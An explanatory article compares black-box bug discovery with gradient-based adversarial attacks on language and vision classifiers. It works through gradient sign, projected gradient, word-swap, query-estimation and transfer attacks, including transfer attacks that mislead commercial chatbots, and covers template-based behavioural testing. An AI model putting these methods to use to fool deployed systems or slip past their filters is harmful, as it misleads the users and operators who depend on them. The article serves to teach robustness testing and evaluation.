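# Black-box bug discovery and gradient-based adversarial attacks: what each reveals about deployed language and vision models

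## Two ways of looking for a model's failures

Black-box bug discovery and gradient-based adversarial attacks are two families of methods for finding failures in trained machine-learning models. In black-box bug discovery, a tester sends the model inputs, reads its outputs and looks for patterns in the mistakes. In a gradient-based attack, the tester uses the model's internals to compute an input that makes it fail. People use both on text models, such as spam filters and chatbots, and on vision models, such as those for face recognition and driver assistance. The two methods tend to reveal different failures, and it is not obvious how much a developer can conclude from either about the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

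### Classifiers, losses and gradients

The simplest model to test is a classifier, a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier takes a sentence and returns "positive", "negative" or "neutral". An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a word such as "bus". Most classifiers compute a probability for every label and return the most probable one.

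Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which is close to zero when the model gives the correct label a high probability and grows as that probability falls. In ordinary supervised training, developers supply labelled examples and an algorithm adjusts the model to minimise the loss, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

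A gradient is a list of numbers showing how much the loss would change if each part of the input changed slightly. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 brightness values, so its gradient has about 150,000 entries. An attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and raises the loss by slightly increasing the values with positive entries and decreasing those with negative ones. Training uses the same calculus to lower the loss by changing the weights while the examples stay fixed.

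### What the tester can see

Computing a gradient exactly requires the model's weights, which most users do not have. They have black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and see outputs. If the outputs include the model's probabilities (score access), a tester can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the probabilities change. With label-only access, the model returns only its final answer, which for a chatbot is the text of the reply without the probabilities of its words. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) observes that real products rarely expose scores, which makes label-only access the realistic case for most outsiders.

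White-box access, at the opposite extreme, lets the tester read the model's weights and internal activations, compute gradients, and retrain the model. Various levels of grey-box access fall between the two, but sources disagree on where grey-box begins. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies access to a language model's word probabilities as grey-box, while NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks that use confidence scores as black-box. NIST's usage is more common in the attack literature.

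Two invented cases show what each kind of search typically finds. In the first, a hotel chain runs a sentiment classifier on its guests' reviews. A tester suspects that the classifier mishandles negation and writes 200 short sentences such as "The room wasn't dirty" and "Breakfast was not bad". The classifier labels 140 of them negative. The tester has seen only the classifier's labels, but can describe the failure in a few words, predict which future reviews will trigger it, and be fairly sure that guests are writing such reviews this week.

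In the other case, a tester has the weights of an image classifier and a photograph of a lighthouse, which the model labels correctly with 97% probability. The tester computes the gradient, moves every pixel value by one step out of 255 in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats from the new image until the label changes to "teapot". The two pictures look identical side by side. Nobody would produce the altered picture by photographing lighthouses, and the failing inputs have no short description beyond "this photograph plus this pattern". But the tester now knows that an image the model gets wrong is very close to one it gets right, and that someone who wanted the wrong answer could cause it.

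### Where the methods came from

Black-box testing is older than modern machine learning. Software engineers use the term for checking whether a program does what it should, without reading its code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which brought the practice to language models, traces it to a 1995 textbook by Boris Beizer. One advantage is that the same tests work on any program meant to do the same job, including one bought from a third party. In software engineering, white-box testing means choosing inputs that exercise particular paths through the code. Both methods are used to find ordinary bugs, and their names refer only to whether the tester can see the code.

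Research on gradient-based attacks took off in December 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They posed an optimisation problem: given an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, find the smallest change $r$ for which $f(x+r)=l$ while the pixel values stay in their legal range. By solving it approximately, they made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a random selection of photographs "ostrich", with a typical change of about 0.65% of the brightness range. In experiments on handwritten digits with two small networks, computed changes averaging about 0.06 (on a scale from 0 to 1) caused errors on every digit, while larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused none. The altered digits also fooled networks that had not been used to compute the changes, at rates between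 2% and 87% depending on the pair of networks.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) independently developed gradient-based attacks, with security in mind, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that went online four years later. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, point to earlier work from 2004, in which researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a simple filter while leaving the message readable. They call it a misconception that the field started in 2014, when the results on deep networks began to draw wide attention.

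### Access and aim

The hotel tester and the lighthouse tester had different access and asked different questions. The hotel tester wanted to know which reviews the classifier gets wrong in normal use, while the lighthouse tester wanted to know the worst that a small change could do. Neither question requires a particular kind of access.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a formula for the worst-case question that makes this plain. For a sample of $n$ inputs it comes to:

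$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon}\;L\big(f(x_i+r),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the inputs and $y_i$ its correct label; $f$ is the model and $L$ the loss; $r$ is a change added to the input, $\|r\|$ is the size of that change, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. The formula averages the loss on the worst altered version of each input. Without the maximum, and with $r$ set to zero, it becomes the ordinary average loss, which a tester can estimate from a few hundred or a few thousand samples. A behavioural tester such as the hotel's instead measures the failure rate separately on each group of inputs that users might plausibly send. The formula doesn't depend on what the tester can see. Access affects only how closely a tester can approach the maximum, which is usually impossible to compute exactly.

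Asking about the worst case is useful even where there is no adversary. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random trials. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. A search designed to cause the failure might find it.

Two choices of access and two of aim give four combinations, each with a well-known method. CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues, is a way of writing behavioural tests (sets of inputs with expected outputs, each testing one ability), and it needs only the model's outputs. The Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, needs only the model's final labels, but it looks for worst-case failures. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and takes small random steps towards the original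 photograph, keeping only those after which the answer is still wrong. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack when the weights are available, takes repeated gradient steps and after each one brings the image back within the permitted amount of change. The least familiar combination uses gradients to look for failures that users could encounter. DeepXplore, by Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), does this. It found, for example, a slightly darkened road scene that made a driving model steer into a guardrail.

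| | Aim: failures users meet | Aim: worst cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-box access** | CheckList | Boundary Attack |
| **White-box access** | DeepXplore | Projected gradient descent |

Common usage merges the choice of what to test for with the choice of how much access to the model the tester has. Ribeiro and colleagues treat "behavioral testing" and "black-box testing" as synonyms. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that white-box access has become the usual setting for robustness tests because it permits the strongest attacks, and NIST gives worst-case testing as the main reason for studying white-box attacks. Merging the two choices makes it hard to compare methods. If a set of negation tests exposes a fault that a gradient attack missed, the reason may be that the attack wasn't set up to look for negation errors.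 A fair test of what gradients add has to keep the question the same and vary only the access.

### What counts as a failure

*Machine Learning Testing* (2019) gives the standard definition of a machine-learning bug as any imperfection that makes a system's behaviour differ from what its users or makers require. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) points out that, taken literally, this definition reduces testing a classifier to searching for wrong predictions. Those are too easy to find, since no useful classifier is perfect and any wrong prediction has many others close to it with the same cause. A tester could report thousands of "bugs" that are all the same problem. The word is better reserved for a repeatable failure on a describable group of inputs that the model ought to handle, as with the hotel's negated sentences.

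An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err, even though the correct answer has not changed. The change can be noticeable. For example, a virus writer trying to evade a detector can change as much of the file as he likes, as long as the virus still works. Adversarial examples can also overlap with bugs. When a spammer misspells a word to get past a filter, the result is an adversarial example, but if the filter fails on that kind of misspelling no matter who types it, the filter also has a bug.

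Claims about adversarial examples mean little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The spammer, for example, wants junk mail classed as legitimate, not the reverse. He can send test messages to his own account and see where they land, which is label-only access. He can reword the message as long as people can still read it. Without that condition, he could trivially beat the filter by sending an innocent message instead. Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness with no threat model is either untestable or immediately false. They also advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, an old rule in cryptography, because such secrets tend to leak. Biggio and Roli add that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows something, such as that an animal classifier was trained on pictures of animals and takes pixels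 as input.

Each of these searches also needs a test oracle, the software-testing term for whatever decides whether an output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, notes that without an automated oracle, a human has to judge each result. The problem is worse in machine learning, because people train models when they cannot write down the correct output for every input. As *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) explains, this leaves no specification to check against.

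The methods in the table get round this in different ways, each of which limits the failures a method can find. People who write behavioural tests supply the expected answers by hand, so they find only the kinds of failure they thought to test for. An attacker reuses the original image's label, assuming that a tiny change cannot turn a lighthouse into something else. That assumption gets weaker as the change grows, and Pei and colleagues complain that it confines adversarial search to invisible alterations unless a person checks the results. They instead run several models built for the same task and treat disagreement as a sign of error. This allows larger changes but misses any mistake that all the models share. Szegedy and colleagues tested altered digits on different networks, and their results suggest that shared mistakes are common.

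### Why it matters that a model is deployed

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the access that different parties typically have to a deployed model. The company that owns the model has everything, including the training data. A business that builds on someone else's model has its own logs and instructions but not the weights. A regulator investigating an accident has only inputs and outputs unless the owner cooperates. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialist evaluators also frequently get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks; two outside bodies had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Developers still decide the terms of access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

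A commercial chatbot also combines its model with standing instructions, stores of documents to consult, and filters on inputs and outputs. Someone testing from outside tests all of these together, which is useful for studying users' experience because users get the whole system. But it makes the model itself harder to study. Casper and colleagues note that queries alone do not let an auditor study a filter separately from the system around it, and Charnock and colleagues warn that such guardrails can hide what the model is capable of. A developer who runs a gradient attack on the model's weights alone, by contrast, may find failures that a filter would have stopped.

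Outsiders can still use gradients, however, by computing an attack on a public model, called the surrogate, and sending the result to the product. This is called a transfer attack. Such attacks used to require much more noticeable changes. In *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025), which used a basic gradient method, changes too small to see did not carry over to commercial models. More elaborate methods now do much better. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed small image changes on three public models and misled ten commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, in 77.1% of attempts on average. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind* (2026), three commercial chatbots described a dog when given an altered photograph of a panda through their ordinary web pages.

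## Theory: what a gradient tells a tester that queries do not

Suppose two testers want to find the change to a photograph that most increases an image classifier's loss, within a fixed limit on every pixel. One has the model's weights, and the other can see only the scores it outputs. With enough queries, the second tester could in principle learn everything about the loss that the first can, because a gradient only describes how outputs respond to inputs, but having the weights makes this much less work.

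The saving comes from backpropagation, which computes gradients by working backward through the model's calculation, from the loss to the input. One backward pass takes about as much computing as a few ordinary runs of the model, and it yields the gradient's entry for every input value, whether there are ten or 150,000.

### One step along the gradient

The simplest gradient attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it by treating the loss as a straight line near the original image. Write $g$ for the gradient at the image $x$, with one entry $g_i$ per pixel value. For a small change $r$,

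$$L(x+r)\;\approx\;L(x)+\sum_i g_i\,r_i$$

Now suppose that no pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$. Each term of the sum depends on one pixel value only, so the attacker can choose them separately. The best choice is to move each value by the full $\epsilon$, upwards where $g_i$ is positive and downwards where it is negative:

$$r=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\qquad \text{which raises the loss by about}\quad \epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

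This is the gradient sign attack, or "fast gradient sign method". Goodfellow and colleagues used it to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, by shifting each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record.

For a model that only adds up weighted inputs, the straight-line approximation is exact and the attack is the worst possible change of its size. The same paper shows this with a logistic regression, a model of this kind, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, and 99% when the attack moved each pixel by a quarter of its range. So even a simple, shallow model can have adversarial examples if it has many inputs.

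A worked case shows why the number of inputs matters. Take a linear model that computes a score from a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has $d = 150{,}528$ values, and let every weight have the same size $m$, some positive and some negative. The gradient sign attack moves each value in the helpful direction, so all the contributions add up and the score moves by $\epsilon m d$. A random change of the same size moves each value up or down by $\epsilon$ at the toss of a coin. Most of the contributions then cancel, and what remains is typically about $\epsilon m\sqrt{d}$. The ratio of the two is

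$$\frac{\epsilon m d}{\epsilon m \sqrt d}=\sqrt d=\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 388$$

With weights of 0.001 and a step of one brightness level out of 255, the attack moves the score by 0.59, compared with 0.0015 for a typical random change.

The assumption of equal weights matters little. If the weights follow a bell curve instead, the ratio under a per-pixel limit falls to about 310. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the ratio is 388 whatever the weights are. Trying many random changes and keeping the best also helps little. The best of a thousand typically moves the score slightly more than three times as far as a single random change, which is still less than 1% of the distance the gradient moves it. The best of a million moves it about 1.3% of that distance.

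Deep networks are not linear, so extending the calculation to them takes a further argument, which Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) gave in *Robustness of classifiers*. The decision boundary is the surface in image space where the model's answer switches from one label to another. They proved that if this surface is nearly flat close to the image, then reaching it in a random direction takes, up to a constant, $\sqrt d$ times as large a change as reaching it by the shortest route. An attacker who can search for the best change within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions needs about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the shortest distance. If the subspace has 1% as many dimensions as the full space, that is about ten times the shortest distance.

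They checked the formula on four image classifiers, with 1,000 images each and subspaces down to a hundredth of the full dimension. The measured distances were on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones. That is good evidence that the boundaries of those networks were close to flat over the relevant distances, though all four are small or old by current standards. The gap also widens as inputs get larger. In a toy problem with a linear classifier, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) held the worst-case distance constant while adding inputs, and the amount of random noise that the classifier could tolerate kept growing. At 2,500 inputs it was at least 15 times the worst-case distance. (The square root of 2,500 is 50. The measured gap is smaller because the paper counted noise as harmful once it changed 1% of answers.)

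Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that deep networks have adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where a network's response bends along a line from an image to its attacked version. If this linear explanation were right, the response would not bend between the two images. It did, and it bent more often in the direction of the gradient sign attack than in random directions. A linear estimate can still give an attacker the right direction over a short distance, but it becomes inaccurate if the attacker follows it too far.

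### Many small steps

The remedy is to take shorter steps and compute a new gradient after each. Projected gradient descent does this with the update

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient at the current image and $y$ is the correct label. The projection $\Pi$ moves the image to the nearest point within the permitted set of changes. When the limit applies to each pixel, projection clips each value to its permitted range. For example, if a pixel started at 120 and may change by up to 8, any value above 128 becomes 128 and any value below 112 becomes 112. The method is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. To get one particular wrong label, the attacker replaces $y$ with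 that label and takes steps that decrease the loss instead.

The attack usually starts from a random point within the permitted set, and the attacker can run it many times from different points. Different starting points can lead to different results because the loss has many local peaks, points from which every small step lowers it, and the attack stops at whichever one it reaches. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran the attack from 100,000 random points for each of several images of digits and small objects. The peaks were about as far apart as randomly chosen points, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them, with no outliers.

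From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than projected gradient descent. If so, a tester who runs this attack properly has a fair estimate of what other gradient attacks could achieve. The conjecture does not cover what other kinds of search might find.

### Swapping words

Text can't be changed in small steps the way an image can. A pixel's brightness can go from 120 to 121, but there is no comparably small change to the word "good". *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) still uses gradients, by estimating how a complete swap would change the loss.

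A language model first turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the word in later calculations. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at each position. Call it $g_i$ for position $i$. Replacing word $a$ with word $b$ at that position changes the embedding from $e_a$ to $e_b$, and the same straight-line approximation as before gives

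$$\Delta L\;\approx\;(e_b-e_a)\cdot g_i$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "good" at (0.1, 0.5) and "decent" at (0.4, 0.3), and the gradient at that position were (2, −1). Replacing "good" with "decent" changes the embedding by (0.3, −0.2), so the estimated rise in the loss is 0.3 × 2 + (−0.2) × (−1) = 0.8. Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote an equivalent form of the estimate that treats each character as a list of zeros with a single 1.

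The gradient doesn't depend on the replacement word, so one backward pass is enough to score every replacement. A sentence of 20 words and a vocabulary of 30,000 give 20 × 30,000 = 600,000 candidate swaps, and the attacker can rank them all with one forward pass, one backward pass and a little multiplication. Someone who sees only the model's outputs would have to send a query for each candidate. The difference is larger when the attacker looks for three swaps that work well together. If the search keeps the ten best partial solutions at each stage, HotFlip needs about 30 forward and backward passes, while trying every candidate at each stage would take about 18 million queries.

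The gradient only estimates what those queries would measure exactly, and for text the estimates can be poor because the step from one word to another is long and the loss may curve a great deal along the way. An attacker therefore treats the ranking as a shortlist and runs the model on the top candidates to see which swaps work.

HotFlip attacked a news classifier that read text character by character. It could change up to 10% of an article's characters, and it made the classifier assign wrong labels with at least 90% confidence to more than 90% of the articles. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" switched the label on a story about Soweto's centenary from world news to science and technology.

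Ebrahimi and colleagues' method did much worse against a classifier that read whole words. Swapping "good" for "bad" would change the loss a great deal, but it would also change the correct answer. They therefore required the new word to be the same part of speech and to have a similar embedding, and they did not replace common function words. Under these rules, with one or two swaps, they could make only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences that the model had classified correctly. The gradient ranks swaps by their effect on the loss, not by whether they preserve the sentence's meaning for a reader, so a tester needs rules like these, or a person, to check the meaning.

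### Estimating the gradient from outputs

A tester without the weights can still estimate the gradient. The simplest method is finite differences, in which the tester raises one pixel value slightly, then lowers it slightly, and measures how much the loss differs between the two.

$$g_i\;\approx\;\frac{L(x+h\,u_i)-L(x-h\,u_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is a small number and $u_i$ is a change of size one to value $i$ alone. The error shrinks with the square of $h$, so the estimate can be very accurate until $h$ is so small that rounding errors matter. But each entry takes two queries, so one gradient for the photograph of 150,528 values takes 301,056 queries, and projected gradient descent needs a new gradient at every step. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked a network that takes slightly larger images, for which one gradient would take 536,406 queries. They avoided this by updating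 128 values at a time, and by first searching for a coarse 32-by-32-pixel pattern that they then enlarged to cover the image.

A cheaper approach gives up on measuring each entry and tests random patterns that change every pixel at once. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, fed estimates of this kind into projected gradient descent. In the simplest version the tester draws $q$ random directions $u_1,\dots,u_q$, each of length one, and computes

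$$\hat g=\frac1q\sum_{j=1}^{q}\frac{L(x+\sigma u_j)-L(x)}{\sigma}\,u_j$$

where $\sigma$ is a small step. Directions that raise the loss enter the average with a positive weight and directions that lower it with a negative one, so the average leans towards the true gradient.

*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem that can be used to calculate how closely the estimate aligns with the true gradient. If the $q$ directions are drawn uniformly at random and the image has $d$ values, the estimate captures $q/(d+q-1)$ of the gradient's squared length. With 1,000 directions and 150,528 values, this is 0.66%. Its square root, about 0.08, is roughly the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient, so moving the image along the estimate raises the loss about 8% as fast as moving it along the gradient.

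Eight per cent is about 31 times what a typical random direction achieves and about ten times what the best of a thousand achieves. Averaging does better than picking the best because it uses all thousand measurements. An attack doesn't need an accurate gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) kept the signs of the true gradient for a random 20% of pixel values and set the rest at random. A single step of size 0.05 with these signs still made a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, mislabel more than 60% of 1,000 photographs. The linear case explains why, since the fifth of the signs taken from the true gradient contributes a fifth of the full effect, which is still about 78 times the effect of a typical random change.

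They also proved that random-direction estimates are close to the best possible use of a limited number of queries for a tester who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. Testers usually know something, though, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries. Gradients at successive steps of an attack were also similar, with a cosine of about 0.9 in the paper's measurements, so one step's estimate is a good starting point for the next.

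A tester can also use scores without estimating a gradient, by randomly changing part of the image, keeping the change if the loss rises, and repeating. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) report that efficient random searches of this type were the strongest way at the time to use full scores under a fixed limit on how much the image could change. These searches beat blind sampling because each successful change builds on the earlier ones.

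A tester who sees only labels cannot measure the loss. A tiny change to almost any image leaves its label the same, so the tester learns nothing. The exception is an image right at the decision boundary, where a tiny change switches the label in one direction but not in the other. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack stays near the boundary but discards every step that restores the correct answer. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) realised that the discarded steps also contain information.

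Their attack starts from an image that the model already labels wrongly and repeats three moves. First it finds the boundary by binary search. It blends the wrong image with the original half and half, checks the label, and keeps halving the interval in which the label switches. Ten queries narrow that interval to about a thousandth of its length. Next it takes many tiny random steps from the boundary and computes

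$$\hat g=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

where $B$ is the number of steps, $\delta$ is their size, and $\phi$ is +1 if the model's answer is wrong and −1 if it is right. As $\delta$ shrinks, the average of such estimates points in the direction that leads most steeply into the wrong answer. Last, the attack moves the image that way, deeper into the region of wrong answers, and a new binary search from there reaches the boundary at a point closer to the original.

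On a perfectly flat boundary, a thousand yes-or-no answers give an estimate with a cosine of about 0.065, not much worse than the 0.08 from a thousand scores. Label-only search needs extra queries mainly to reach the boundary and stay on it. A tester who has no point on the boundary can also build a substitute for the missing score. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues did this by repeatedly adding random noise to an image and counting how often the target label appeared.

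The table collects these figures for an image of 150,528 values. The changes it compares have equal Euclidean length, over which the loss is assumed to be nearly linear and the boundary nearly flat.

| Direction of the change | Effect relative to the true gradient |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 0.26% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | about 0.8% |
| Estimate from 1,000 labels at the boundary | about 6.5% |
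| Estimate from 1,000 scores | about 8% |
| True gradient, from one backward pass | 100% |

### Borrowing another model's gradient

A transfer attack avoids most of these queries. The attacker finds the change that most raises the loss of a surrogate $f'$,

$$r=\arg\max_{\|z\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f'(x+z),\,y\big)$$

and sends $x+r$ to the target model $f$. In the strict version, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses, the attacker sends no queries at all to the target while preparing the attack.

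This works to the extent that the two models' gradients point the same way. By the reasoning above, if the cosine between them is 0.1, following the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss a tenth as fast as following the target's own. That is better than following a direction estimated from a thousand score queries. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies this alignment and the size of the target's own gradient as two of the conditions for transfer. The size matters because a model whose loss reacts strongly to small input changes is easier to fool with a poorly aimed change.

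An attacker with no suitable surrogate can train one by sending inputs to the target and using its answers as labels. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes surrogates with over 100,000 weights trained on just 2,000 labels. That is too few to copy the target exactly, since other researchers had needed 108,200 labels to recover a network of only 2,225 weights. But an attack needs only the direction of the gradient, and in the paper's experiments, attacks transferred better from surrogates whose gradient signs matched the target's more often. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) reports attacks on two classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which used 800 queries each and caused errors on 96% and 89% of the altered inputs, respectively.

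Predicting which surrogate will work is much harder. *Defense That Attacks* argues that robust models make better surrogates, which might be because attacks on them have more to overcome. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no such pattern. It ranked 68 defended models by their robustness to white-box attack, drew one from each tenth of the ranking, and found correlations between robustness and transfer success ranging from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With only about ten models, a correlation of 0.5 could easily be chance, so the result neither establishes a relationship nor rules out a moderate one. Similarity between models may matter more than robustness. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 59 black-box attacks, found that adversarial examples transfer better between models trained in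 the same way.

According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), a common test set-up is so permissive that a well-chosen surrogate alone can produce high success rates, which overstate how well the attack method transfers. Conversely, when no attack transfers, the tester may have picked the wrong surrogates. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can test every attack on every possible surrogate, and recommends using at least three, including one that closely resembles the model under test and one that does not. That seems a sensible use of a limited budget, but it puts no upper limit on how well an attack built on an untried surrogate could work.

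Queries and surrogates also work well together. Cheng and colleagues bias their random directions towards the surrogate's gradient and derive how strong the bias should be. By their formula, a tester using 50 random directions per estimate on the 150,528-value photograph should skip those queries and use the surrogate's gradient alone once its cosine with the true gradient exceeds about 0.026. The two gradients are still almost perpendicular at that point, but an estimate from 50 random directions in so many dimensions is typically even less aligned with the true gradient.

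### What a clean random test establishes

All the output-only methods described so far use each output to decide what to do next or to build up an estimate. Much ordinary testing is simpler. The tester draws a sample of inputs, runs the model, and counts the errors. This works well for a different purpose, which is measuring how often the model fails on inputs like those sampled.

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 reviews at random from last month's and the hotel chain's sentiment classifier gets all of them right. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at the usual 95% level of confidence:

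$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.003$$

The tester can say with 95% confidence that the classifier fails on no more than about 0.3% of reviews. In general, the bound after $n$ clean tests is close to $3/n$, so showing that a failure is rarer than one in a million takes about three million clean tests. The calculation works for any model, from a linear filter to a large language model, provided that the draws are independent and whoever judges the answers does so correctly.

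The bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled, and next month's reviews may differ from last month's. Even if they don't, a chain with 40,000 reviews a month could still have 120 misread, and those errors may be concentrated in one kind of review. If one review in 10,000 mixes two languages, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including any. The classifier could misread every such review and still pass the test.

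The bound limits how often failures occur when nobody is looking for them, so it is not informative about an adversary. An adversary who finds one failing input can send it every time, which makes the failure rate on their messages 100%, while the rate on everyone else's stays below 0.3%.

More random tests do not solve this. In the linear model, suppose an image's label changes once the score has moved a tenth as far as the gradient sign attack can move it. The attack succeeds easily, but a random pattern of the same size would have to move the score about 39 times as far as such patterns typically do. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sums of independent terms, puts the chance of that below one in $10^{300}$. A tester could try a million random patterns, see no failure, and correctly conclude that random noise almost never fools the model on this image, even though one backward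 pass would find a pattern that does.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared such models to a Potemkin village because they work on typical inputs but fail on unusual ones. Random testing draws mostly typical inputs by design, so it can miss those failures, but it can estimate how often a model fails on the inputs most users send. The hotel tester found 140 errors in 200 negated sentences, which puts the estimated failure rate for such sentences between about 63% and 76%. A gradient can't provide this kind of estimate because it contains no information about which inputs people send.

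### What gradients leave open

A gradient attack tests a model only against changes the tester permits. If each pixel in a photo of a lighthouse may change by up to eight brightness levels, the result does not show how the model would handle the same lighthouse in fog or photographed from a boat. The tester can permit other changes, such as rotations or word swaps, but has to think of them first, which is also the main weakness of hand-written tests.

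What an attack finds also depends on the loss. Raising the loss on the correct label finds inputs that the model mislabels, while lowering the loss on "teapot" finds inputs that it labels a teapot. A tester might attack a chatbot using the loss on one forbidden sentence, but if the attack fails to produce that sentence, the chatbot may still express the same content in other words. A poorly chosen loss can also stop the search from working. Chen, Zhang and colleagues noticed that well-trained classifiers often give nearly all the probability to one label, which leaves little variation in the others to guide the search. They had to take logarithms of the probabilities to make their attack effective. Some parts of a deployed system, such as a filter that looks up banned words in a list, have no useful gradient, but a tester can still query them.

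A failed attack does not prove that a model is safe, because the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the worst case and a proof needs an upper bound. The two bounds coincide for a linear model. The gradient sign attack moves the score by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, where $w_i$ are the weights, and no permitted change can move it further, so if that is too little to change the label, the label is safe. In a deep network, the attack stops at a local peak, which may not be the highest. It may also fail because of gradient masking, in which the model's gradients mislead the search. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their 100,000 restarts do not rule out isolated peaks with a much higher loss. Even for a black-and-white digit of 28 by 28 pixels, the set of permitted changes is a box with $2^{784}$ corners, so 100,000 starting points cover very little of it.

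## Designed tests and assisted searches that use only outputs

Random samples easily miss rare kinds of input, but a tester who suspects that a model fails on one of them can write such inputs on purpose. The tester needs an idea of which failures to look for and a correct answer to compare with the model's output. With CheckList, people supply most of both. Newer methods use other models for much of this work, which speeds up the search but makes it harder to know whether each test is sound.

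### A grid of abilities and test types

CheckList organises the tester's ideas in a grid, with a row for each ability the model might need and a column for each type of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten abilities to start with, including vocabulary, negation, names, typos, fairness and the order of events. The tester then works out what each ability means for the model being tested. For the hotel chain's classifier, the order of events matters when a guest writes that they used to hate the place and now love it.

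The columns differ in how the tester knows the right answer. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs that the tester labels by hand, like a unit test in software. For example, "The food is not poor" should be classified as positive or neutral. An invariance test changes an existing input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in only one direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

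Invariance and directional tests compare one output with another, so they work on unlabelled text. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It only partly solves the oracle problem, the difficulty of knowing the correct output for a test input, because a model can be consistently wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every review negative would pass every invariance test.

Templates turn one idea into many test cases. A program fills the three slots in "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" with every combination of entries from three lists, so eight negations, ten verbs and twelve nouns give 960 sentences. A language model can suggest words for these lists by filling in a blank, as in "I really ___ the flight", and the tester then sorts the suggestions into positive, negative and neutral.

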